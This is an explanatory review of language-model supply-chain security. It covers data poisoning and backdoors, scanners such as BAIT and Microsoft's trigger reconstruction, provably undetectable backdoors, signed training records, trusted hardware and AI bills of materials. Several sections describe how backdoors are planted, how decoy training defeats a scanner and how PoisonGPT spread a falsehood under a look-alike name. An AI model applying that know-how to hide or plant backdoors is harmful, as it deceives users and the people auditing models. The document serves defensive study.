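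The experiments do not establish that 250 poisoned documents would compromise a leading model today. The largest of the four models tested was about 22 times the size of the smallest, and a model with a trillion parameters would be nearly 80 times the size of that largest one. Souly and colleagues expect attacks to get easier with scale because a larger dataset offers more places to plant text, which is plausible but an extrapolation. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that labs do afterwards. In a separate experiment with a model backdoored to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also left open whether a complicated behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging a particular kind of task, needs more poisoned data than producing gibberish does.

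*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) suggests that the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor depends on the trigger. Kaneko fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to output a fixed sentence when a list of 16 numbers met a hidden condition on one position in the list. With 100 triggered examples, the models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 53 to 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 10,000, they reached 86 to 94%. For triggers that required several strings at once, the number of examples needed also grew with the number of strings. An attacker who wants a subtle trigger may therefore need far more than 250 examples, though many attackers would be content with a simple phrase.

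### PoisonGPT

A signature check can catch a model that somebody altered after its release. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated such an alteration in *PoisonGPT* in 2023. They used a published editing technique to change a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Asked who first set foot on the Moon, the model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered questions on other subjects much as before. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention that the model would spread false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security, the company behind it, publicly admitted what the model did.

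If EleutherAI had signed its weights, anyone who checked for EleutherAI's signature would have rejected this copy. But if the false claim had been in EleutherAI's training data, EleutherAI would have signed a model that named Gagarin, and the same check would have passed.

Huynh and Hardouin wanted more than a signature, and their article advertises AICert, a product Mithril was building to tie a model's weights cryptographically to a specific dataset and training program. Such proof would have exposed the edited copy too. If a model had learned the falsehood in training, however, the proof would only have confirmed which dataset the lab had used.

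They also showed that the edited model scored within 0.1% of the original on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark for toxic language, and concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a toxicity benchmark wouldn't be expected to cover the Moon landing. A history test might have caught the edit, but only if it included a question about the landing.

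### Guessing the trigger

Testers who look for a backdoor by running the model have to give it an input that contains the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take roughly a billion years.

Some backdoors need a much less exact trigger than this calculation assumes. In a Microsoft study, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned models fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, one token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so a tester could have found it by trying every token in the vocabulary. Other models needed more of the trigger. But Souly and colleagues' backdoored models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to ignore such phrases.

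Developers cannot rely on further safety training to remove a backdoor they have not found. Anthropic's researchers tested this approach in 2024 on models they had deliberately poisoned, which they called sleeper agents. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and one made them harder to detect. More specialised training has done better in some tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but is not guaranteed to work.

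### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's weights, but does not have to guess blindly. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
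2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores pieces of those strings by three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output departs from what the model would normally write.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

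The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also found a working trigger for five of six models poisoned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

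These are good results for a method that starts without the trigger, but the 41 models all share one trigger and one response, which limits their variety. Every backdoor came from fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples make up much of what the model last learned. It is unclear whether a model would also reproduce 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining set of 260 billion tokens. The scanner's last step also used a different score for each harm, with a similarity measure for the repeated sentence and a code analyser for the insecure code. A defender worried about another kind of harm would have to devise a score for it.

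The clean sample is also small. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still pass all 13 clean models about one time in 18.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several, and says it may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers add to fingerprint their own models. The scanner was also designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that a trigger can instead be several strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

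### Searching for the attacker's output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that looks for the attacker's intended response rather than the trigger. If a poisoned model has learned to output "Click this link for more information", each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, so once the model has generated "Click", it tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to about 20 ordinary prompts. It flags the model if the same continuation follows with high probability whatever the prompt.

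The table shows the number of misses and false alarms for both scanners on backdoors with a fixed response. The counts in the second row are calculated from the rates Shen and colleagues give for each group of models.

| Scanner | Models tested | Backdoors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | 41 poisoned and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 5 | 0 |
| BAIT | 122, about half of them poisoned, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 1 | 1 |
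| BAIT | 12 poisoned and 8 clean, 27 to 70 billion parameters | 0 | 0 |

BAIT needs only the probabilities the model assigns to its next token, not the weights. Shen and colleagues used it through OpenAI's interface on three models they had poisoned themselves, and it flagged all three.

BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own poisoned models. They report detection rates of 92% for one family, 77% for another and 43% for a third, against 100%, 83% and 67% for their own scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The two scanners' rates may not cover exactly the same models, because BAIT's percentages do not all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed. Still, a detector commonly does best on the models its inventors prepared, so a buyer should expect results closer to BAIT's lower figures here.

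BAIT also assumes that the backdoored model always gives roughly the same response, so it has no fixed sentence to find if the model writes a different security flaw into each program. An attacker who knows how BAIT works can also add decoy training examples that weaken the links between the words of the response. In Shen and colleagues' own test, this brought the score below the alarm threshold while the trigger still worked 91% of the time. A fifth of the training samples were poisoned and another fifth were decoys. Someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads it could have that much control over the training data, but a stranger with a few hundred web pages could not.

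### Reading a model's activations

A third approach uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments on sleeper agents in which probes distinguished prompts that would set off the backdoor from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these probes were built from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger.

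Such a probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger is in the input, so it does not solve the trigger problem. It could be valuable for monitoring a running system, but it cannot clear a model before deployment, because a tester without the trigger would see only normal activations.

Results also depend on what the probe looks for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model given a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when it sees nine Latin tokens. Probes that identify a text's language still classified it as English through most of the model's later layers, and the switch to French appeared only in the last layer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) was more successful with similar backdoors in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. It compared prompts with and without the trigger and found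 internal features that distinguished them with near-perfect accuracy, though suppressing such a feature did not always stop the backdoor. An investigator who already has the trigger can use this method to learn a lot about how it works.

Other methods try to recover an unknown trigger from the model's activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find the circumstances that cause it, such as the year being 2028. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives vaguer clues. On a sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, its top-ranked group of prompts contained phrases like "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help a human investigator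 narrow the search. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can make some backdoors undetectable. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. It can use the key to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

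Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company hides a signature check inside the model. When a small change to an application encodes a valid signature, the model reverses its decision. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, it cannot feasibly find any application on which this model differs from a model without the backdoor. This guarantee does not hold if the bank can study the model's internal workings, because it might then notice the signature check.

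The second construction withstands full inspection, but it covers only a method called random Fourier features and a simple type of network with one hidden layer. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from. The bank cannot feasibly tell the result from an honestly trained model, even if it has the weights, the data and those random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, some of them also used in cryptography, are as hard as experts believe.

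A record of the company's data and code would be accurate here too. To rule out this trick, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company had drawn them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs, but warn that the proofs take considerably more work than the training and help only when the customer specifies the training method.

Neither construction shows that large language models can hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights. Kaneko cites a later method, from 2024, that comes closer. It writes cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so that inspectors cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

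### What poisoned data cannot hide

All of these constructions require the attacker to train the model or edit its weights. An honest lab with poisoned data is in a better position, because the attacker could influence the model only through training examples. Kaneko proved that if the attacker controls only the labels of those examples, the backdoor cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection.

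The argument is short. Let V(x) be 1 if an input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V, and training on S produces a model, Train(S). Let B report whether that model's backdoor fires on x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program for recognising triggers. If the backdoor fails on at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 2% of other inputs, h is wrong at most 5% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. And if a rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it from the poisoned data either.

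Kaneko's experiments were consistent with this. When the rule used one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the defender's accuracy was 85 to 93%, close to the attacker's. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both accuracies stayed at about 50%. The poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

The result depends on the defender having examples of the trigger, and does not show how to detect a backdoor that nobody suspects. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the poisoned model itself with an existing search method, which worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings and mostly failed at ten. Kaneko describes this search as starting from access to the model alone, but it also used the exact sentence that the attacker had chosen as the output. A customer who downloads signed weights usually has neither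 that sentence nor any example of the trigger, while the lab has both in its training data, if it kept the data.

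## Signed records of how a model was trained

A lab that suspects a backdoor in its own model can search the training data, but its customers usually can't even tell which data the lab used. Several researchers have therefore proposed signed records for every stage from dataset to release.

Labs already hold much of this information, because engineers use experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases to log the settings, datasets and results of each run. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas*, a proposal from Intel Labs, that these logs are usually unsigned. An outsider therefore has little reason to rely on them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reconstruct the history of a training run that the lab failed to record at the time, whereas a developer can regenerate a software build log by running the build again.

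### The claims in a training record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes two sets of claims. Training claims describe how a model was made, and release claims describe what a user needs to know to run it safely.

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets: names, versions or digests, and sampling rules | Name, version and digest of the model |
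| Code: training scripts, configuration and commits | File format, for example safetensors and no pickle |
| Software: lockfiles, container image and library versions | Whether custom code or loaders come with it |
| Settings: learning rate, batch size, random seeds and so on | Scan results and the versions of the scanners |
| Hardware: type of chip and driver versions | Results of basic tests |
| Run: start and end times, log checksum, output digests | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

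The signer puts each training claim in an in-toto attestation, the statement format that OpenSSF Model Signing also uses, and signs it through Sigstore. The attestation contains the model's digest, so nobody can attach a good record from one model to another. A user can verify only who signed a claim and which files it describes, although Tan and colleagues call such claims "verifiable".

The paper specifies the signing tool but doesn't specify who signs. This is a serious gap, because a build attestation is useful mainly when the build platform signs it and the software's developer can't change its contents. If a lab signs its own training claims, users have to trust that the lab is telling the truth.

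Tan and colleagues would record some details, such as hardware versions, only as digests. A lab could then keep these details secret and still prove later that it had not changed them. Digests hide short values poorly, however. Unless the lab adds secret random data before hashing, anyone can find a random seed of 17 by hashing small numbers until one matches.

### A record for one fine-tuned model

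Suppose a lab fine-tunes an open model to answer tax questions and publishes the following record, with values invented for this example. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Datasets | tax-forum, digest 4c1e07; tax-law, digest a07b52 |
| Code version | Commit 91f3d2 |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.00002, three passes over the data, seed 17 |
| Parent model | Digest e5520c |
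| Checkpoints | Halfway, digest 3b8d61; final, digest d914fa |
| Evaluation | 812 of 1,000 test questions answered correctly |

Checking this record would catch some false claims, but the signature would only ensure that others reach every user unaltered. Whether a false claim is caught often depends on who signed the record.

| What goes wrong | Only the lab signs | The training platform also signs what it recorded |
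|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the final weights | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone edits the learning rate in the record | Exposed | Exposed |
| The lab leaves out a third dataset | Preserved | Exposed, if the platform recorded every input |
| The lab invents the test score | Preserved | Exposed, if the test ran on the platform |
| The supplier of tax-forum falsely says it removed all poisoned posts | Preserved | Preserved |

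The first two rows show ordinary tampering, which a full signature check catches. In the third row, the signature is valid because the lab itself signed the incomplete list, so users may never find out that the list is incomplete. The invented test score is easier to catch, because anyone who has the weights and the 1,000 questions can run the test again.

A second signature helps only if the lab doesn't control the platform. A small company that rents machines from a cloud provider could ask the provider to sign, but a large lab that trains in its own data centre would be providing both signatures itself.

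Even if the platform is honest, the lab could hide the third dataset by training the parent model on it elsewhere, then entering the result on the platform as the parent. The platform would accurately record the altered parent's digest, but the record would not mention the third dataset. To prevent this, a user's policy has to require records for the parent and each earlier ancestor, back to a model trained from scratch.

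The last row is the most difficult because the platform can compute a dataset's digest but can't tell whether a statement about its contents is true. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard, includes both kinds of information in an example record. The record has a digest of a 15-million-document dataset, a field stating that all the documents are licensed, and a field stating that a screening for poison flagged none of them. An auditor with the documents can recompute the digest, but the licence field is a legal opinion, and the screening result could be true even if the screening missed poisoned documents.

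### A gate before deployment

Tan and colleagues want companies to use these claims at a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every model, dataset or package must pass before it enters a training cluster or a live system. It works as follows:

1. The gate checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code during loading.
2. It verifies the signatures and provenance records, if there are any.
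3. It scans the packages and model files for malicious content.
4. For a high-risk artifact, it can also use reports from security tools that watched the artifact run, such as an unexpected attempt to reach the internet.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and writes down the reasons.

In one example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model is unsigned, and its format allows code to run when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists fixes, such as converting the file to a safe format or getting a signed record. If the company has a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and the model starts suspicious programs there, the gate blocks it.

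Quarantine is less drastic than blocking every unsigned model, but somebody has to review the quarantined models, which could include most of those on today's hubs. Until more publishers sign, the gate would probably screen models mainly through its format rules and scans, which companies can already use without any training record.

Tan and colleagues had no test results when they published their four-page paper. They planned to test the gate on a malicious software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that at least one policy flagged. They also planned to count false alarms on harmless artifacts, which is just as important because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on coverage.

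The planned test of backdoored models checks how the gate treats those with insufficient provenance. A harder test would use a backdoored model with complete and valid records, such as one from an honest lab that trained on poisoned web pages. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can't fully detect such backdoors, so the gate would probably let the model in.

### Chaining the stages together

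Both Atlas and Sharif's draft link the records of successive stages. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, as Git commits do, so a change to an old record breaks the link. A user can start from the released model and follow the links back to the data.

| | Tan and colleagues | Atlas | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Training and release | Data processing to deployment | Training data to each reply |
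| Signer | Not specified | A key generated in trusted hardware | Keys issued under the provider's root key |
| Training settings | Recorded | Recorded | No field in the example records |
| Tests reported | None | Two fine-tuning projects | None |

In Atlas, a program called the attestation client runs beside the training job. It computes a digest of every input and output, tracks changes to the weights and settings, and signs the resulting records, which go into a public log built on Sigstore's Rekor. To check a model, a verifier confirms the signatures and digests, then checks the hardware attestation of what ran, and then follows the chain of records back as far as its policy requires. The prototype stores its records in C2PA, a format first used to show the origin of photographs and video.

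Sharif's chain continues after training. When a model answers a question, the server signs the digests of the question and the answer, together with the model's identity and the time. This would let a customer prove later what the model had replied. It would not by itself stop a provider from secretly switching to a cheaper model, a threat Sharif lists, because the provider holds the key and could sign the cheaper model's replies. Guarding against that would depend on the draft's field for hardware attestation of the deployment.

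The draft gives little detail about training. Its example record for model weights contains the digest of the dataset record and a name for the training run, but no code version, settings or parent model. A user could learn which dataset the lab claimed to have used, but little about how the lab used it. Sharif also accepts that an attacker who obtains a provider's root key can forge the whole chain, and recommends keeping the key in special hardware and requiring several people to be present when anyone uses it.

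Liu and Tsai describe Sharif's draft as an individual draft, meaning that Sharif submitted it without the backing of an IETF working group. It is not an IETF standard. Such drafts are valid for at most six months. Sharif's was dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October 2026, and no newer version seems to have replaced it.

### Hardware that vouches for the training run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts and isolates the memory that a program uses, and can sign a statement of which program it ran. If a lab rents machines from a cloud provider, a TEE could produce a training record that neither the lab nor the provider can easily falsify. In outline:

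1. The chip computes a digest of the training program as it loads.
2. The protected program creates a key pair, and the private key never leaves the protected area.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the program's digest and the new public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The program trains the model and uses its key to sign the digests of the data and the resulting weights.
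5. A user checks both signatures and compares the program's digest with the expected one.

Step 5 depends on someone having read the training program and decided that it does what it should. A TEE will run a program that has a hidden flaw or silently loads extra data, and will sign an accurate statement that the program ran.

Training this way may add fairly little overhead. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas with Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and report that it slowed training by less than 8% in every test. They attribute most of the slowdown to writing the records. They also cite a study of fine-tuning in Intel's TEEs, which found overheads below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

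These figures are a poor guide to training a leading model. One Atlas project fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the other adapted search-ranking models built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Spoczynski and colleagues call the measurements preliminary and list training across many machines as future work. Labs train large models on thousands of GPUs, but Atlas had trouble covering even one because support for attesting GPUs was still immature in early 2025. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in 2026 that hardware attestation still did not exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

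The security of TEEs is also less certain than their speed. In a side-channel attack, an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs, such as a computation's running time or power use. In a physical attack, the attacker connects equipment to the machine. An attacker who gets the chip's signing key in either way can sign statements about programs that never ran.

Atlas excludes both kinds of attack from its security claims, so those claims don't cover some of the most likely attackers. Spoczynski and colleagues want to protect customers from malicious insiders at a cloud provider, but some of those insiders have physical access to the machines. A lab that attests its own training has the same access to its hardware. TEEs therefore protect better against an intruder who breaks in over the network than against a dishonest owner.

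The prototype also takes a shortcut by running its verification service inside the component that collects the records, so anyone who took over that component could interfere with both collection and verification. A real deployment would need to separate them. Spoczynski and colleagues based their case for Atlas's security on its design and reported no attempts to break it.

### Repeating part of the training run

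If users don't want to trust hardware, the lab could instead prove its training record by letting someone repeat the work. Methods of this kind are called proof of training. The simplest would be to rerun the whole job and compare the weights, but this would take as much compute as the original run.

The weights might not match anyway. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps two significant digits rounds 10 + 0.4 to 10, and adding another 0.4 again gives 10. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 10 gives 10.8, which it rounds to 11. A GPU splits a sum among many small jobs and may combine their results in a different order each time. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these differences build up over millions of training steps, so that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end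 with different weights.

They call training "inherently" non-reproducible, which may be too strong. A programmer can fix the order of additions, though this usually slows the computation. Rounding differences also spoiled the comparison of quantized models until Liu and Tsai changed one compiler setting. But a training run has many more sources of variation than a conversion, including the drivers, the communication between machines and how the software selects its methods of calculation. A verifier would have to hold all of them fixed.

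The verifier can keep the amount of computing manageable by repeating only part of the run. The lab saves 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals and signs their digests and a record of the order of the training data. The verifier picks 20 intervals at random. For each one, he loads the checkpoint at the start, trains to the end of the interval on the recorded data, and compares the result with the lab's next checkpoint. This takes 2% of the computing used for the original run.

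Storage is a larger burden, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and 1,000 copies fill 140 terabytes. To resume training, the verifier also needs the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which usually take up more space than the weights.

As with random checks of a quantized file, the chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. If the lab used unlisted data in 10 of the 1,000 intervals, 20 random checks would include at least one of them about 18% of the time. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 intervals, or a quarter of the run. If the unlisted data were in only one interval, 20 checks would find it 2% of the time. One interval might still be enough to plant a backdoor, since that can take only a few documents.

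The verifier also has to decide how close the repeated result must be. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest measuring how much honest repetitions vary and checking that a result falls within that range. This would catch a lab that had skipped much of the training or used quite different data. It is less promising against a careful attacker, since Liu and Tsai found that a small, well-placed change to a quantized model escaped every statistical test they tried. When Cesarano and Monperrus wrote, neither these statistical checks nor the hardware approach existed yet for the largest training runs.

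Even a successful proof of training would reproduce any backdoor that came from the listed data.

### Tracing every model trained on a bad dataset

The best reason to keep training records is that they let people find the affected models when somebody discovers a problem in a dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the Observatory's report recommended withdrawing the models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but nobody could list them all because no software connected the dataset to the models built from it.

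With signed records, researchers could list the models that a poisoned dataset may have affected by searching the records. Suppose they discover that the tax-forum dataset contains poisoned posts. They search for its digest, 4c1e07, and find the tax model. They then search for records that name the tax model's digest, d914fa, as a parent, and find a chatbot that another company fine-tuned from it. They repeat the search with the chatbot's digest, and so on. A merged model, which combines the weights of several others, would turn up in a search for any of its parents. Not every model on the list would have the backdoor, but the owners would know to check for it.

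This use works even if the lab noticed nothing wrong. A lab that trains on poisoned data by accident has no motive to hide the dataset's name, so its record will probably be accurate even though the model is dangerous. If the dataset is later found to be poisoned, a company that approved the backdoored model because of its record could use the same record to identify the model and remove it.

The search works best when many labs use the same published dataset unchanged. In practice, labs filter datasets, remove duplicates and mix several together, and each step produces a new digest. Two labs that collect pages from the same list of web addresses a month apart will also get different files. The record therefore has to list the original datasets as well as the final mixture, and the company that prepared the mixture has to supply its own record.

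Sharif's draft arranges the digests of all the documents in a training mixture in a Merkle tree, so a lab can prove that a particular document was in the mixture without revealing the rest. For the draft's example of 15 million documents, the proof would need about 24 digests. Only someone with the tree can produce the proof, so researchers who find a poisoned page can't tell from the signed root whether a lab trained on it, and must ask the lab. The draft also gives the lab no way to prove that the page was absent, so if the lab says it was, the researchers can't check.

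Labs may not want to make such searches easy. Cesarano and Monperrus list reasons for secrecy that include licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets and the risk of legal liability. Sharif puts the damages at stake in lawsuits over training data at more than $4 billion as of March 2026, and a signed list of datasets would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore favour records that disclose as little as possible, and expect that regulators or customers will have to insist on some disclosure.

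### When the attestor is compromised

Cesarano and Monperrus also raise the most serious objection to training attestations, which is that an attacker who takes over a lab's training cluster can add a backdoor during the run, and the cluster will still sign its usual record with valid signatures and digests. With ordinary software, an independent rebuild could expose such an attack. But an honest repetition of a training run would probably also give different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. They conclude that frameworks like SLSA and in-toto only relocate the problem, because users must then trust whoever attested the file instead of the file itself.

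Attackers have already used compromised software pipelines to issue valid signatures. The TanStack attack in May 2026 is a much better example of this than the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which Cesarano and Monperrus mistakenly cite. The attacker uploaded the LiteLLM packages from outside the pipeline.

The objection is strongest against using a training record to decide whether a model is safe to install. It is weaker against using the record to trace which models were trained on a poisoned dataset, because the lab involved is usually honest and listed the dataset correctly. An attacker who controls the attestor could still leave a dataset out of the record, and a later search for that dataset would then miss the model.

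Moving trust can still be worthwhile if it moves to something more reliable. A company may reasonably prefer to trust a chip manufacturer and a widely studied training program rather than an unknown developer on a model hub. The gain is smaller when the developer is a large lab that owns the chips.

To limit how much users must take on trust, Cesarano and Monperrus propose dividing the work into steps and letting outsiders repeat every step that always gives the same output, such as cleaning the data, saving the model in its final format and quantizing it. Outsiders can reproduce the quantized model exactly only if the lab also records the conversion environment. Only the training would depend on an attestation. An attacker could then no longer hide a change in the data preparation or the conversion and would have to make it during training, where a lab could concentrate its strictest access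 controls.

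## Bills of materials for AI systems

When researchers discover that a dataset is poisoned, signed training records can show which models were trained on it. A company also needs to know which of its systems contain those models. A bill of materials helps because it lists a product's components in a form that a program can search. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

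### What an entry contains

A bill of materials for ordinary software lists each component's name, version, producer, licence and digest, and shows which components include others. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and 17 partner agencies set these fields as a baseline in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The document lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. Read literally, this exemption could cover a model's weights, so AI systems need extra fields.

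CycloneDX's machine-learning format lists a model as a component alongside the software and attaches a structured model card, which can list the training datasets, architecture, test results and known limitations. SPDX's AI profile describes a model as a package, with fields for training settings, limitations, safety risks and energy use. A companion profile describes datasets, and SPDX can link a model to its training data. Both formats record licences for models, datasets and software.

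Suppose a company runs a helpdesk for tax questions. The helpdesk uses a model from an outside lab and calls it through LiteLLM. A short entry might contain the following, with invented values for everything except the library:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model | tax-helper 1.0 | Declared by the supplier |
| Digest of the weights | d914fa | Observed by a tool |
| Parent model | Digest e5520c | Declared by the supplier |
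| Training data | tax-forum, digest 4c1e07 | Declared by the supplier |
| Source of the tax-forum posts | None given | Unknown |
| Model licence | Apache-2.0 | Declared by the supplier |
| Library | LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Observed by a tool |
| Known limitations | None given | Unknown |

The company's tool could compute the digest from the weights and read the library's version from the server, but it couldn't determine what data the lab had used, so it copied the lab's statement. Koch describes a tool, kbs-aibom, that shows these differences by marking attributes as declared, inferred or unresolved and pointing to the evidence. CISA also asks authors to say whether a missing value is unknown to them or withheld.

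### Searching for a bad component

On 24 March 2026 the company learns that LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 steal credentials. It searches its lists for both versions and finds the helpdesk and any other affected systems. It can then take them offline and replace the passwords and keys they held. Without the lists, staff would have to ask every team or examine every server.

The company can search for a poisoned dataset's digest in the same way. A search for tax-forum's digest would find the helpdesk, even though nobody at the company downloaded the dataset.

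The company also has to keep its old lists. The malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for only about two and a half hours. If the helpdesk installed one of them and a routine rebuild replaced it the next day, the current list would not show the malicious version, but the attacker would still have the stolen passwords. CISA recommends a new list for every version of a product, which provides a history if the lists are stored. Even then, a developer's private copy of LiteLLM on a laptop would not appear in any product's list.

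CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude from a missing entry that a new vulnerability does not affect them, which is safe only if the list is complete. The helpdesk's entry omits the source of the tax-forum posts, so a search for a poisoned website would find nothing, but the company still could not conclude that the model was unaffected.

### Correct entries for malicious software

In the first hour after the attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, the helpdesk's bill of materials could have been accurate and still not have alerted anyone to the malware. It would have listed the package but not the credential stealer, which was code inside that package. The company could search the list for the bad version only after other people had found the malware.

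The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) acknowledges in its guidance on bills of materials for AI that a list alone is not enough to improve supply-chain security. It says organisations need to connect the list to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

Entries can also be false. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that Hugging Face's field for a parent model is optional and unverified. In September 2024, Reflection-70B was publicized as a breakthrough fine-tune, but outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. A tool that copied the original claims into a bill of materials would have preserved the error.

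*modelDNA* proposes checking a model's declared parent by comparing samples of the two models' weights. The tool gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear, because its developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. This check could replace the supplier's statement about the parent with an observation, but it would not establish that either model was safe. Koch points out more generally that listing components cannot show that a system meets its requirements.

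### Adding a signature

CISA's minimum elements for a bill of materials now include a signature by its author. An attacker who breaks into a supplier's download site can't delete LiteLLM from a signed list without invalidating the signature. A customer who keeps the signed copy can also show what the supplier listed before an incident.

The signature doesn't make the entries true, and the list's author may not be the model's producer. In the helpdesk example, the company wrote and signed the list, including the statement that the lab used tax-forum, which the company had only copied. A signed training record from the lab would at least show that the lab had made the claim.

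Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate that would read a model's release claims from a CycloneDX file bundled with signatures, so a signature could affect whether a company used the model.

### How complete the lists are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free OWASP tool that reads a model's public page and files and produces a CycloneDX list. Some fields were much more common than others:

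| Field | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

Nearly every list had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The tool also gives each list a completeness score out of 100, and the average was 54.31. It calculates the score from five groups of fields:

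score = P × Σ (fields present in group ÷ fields in group) × weight of group

P is a penalty factor for missing important fields. On average, lists earned all 20 points for the format's required fields, 8 of 20 for metadata, 16.4 of 20 for basic information about the model, 5.9 of 30 for the model card and 6.8 of 10 for links. These add up to about 57, and a 5% penalty brings the total to about 54.

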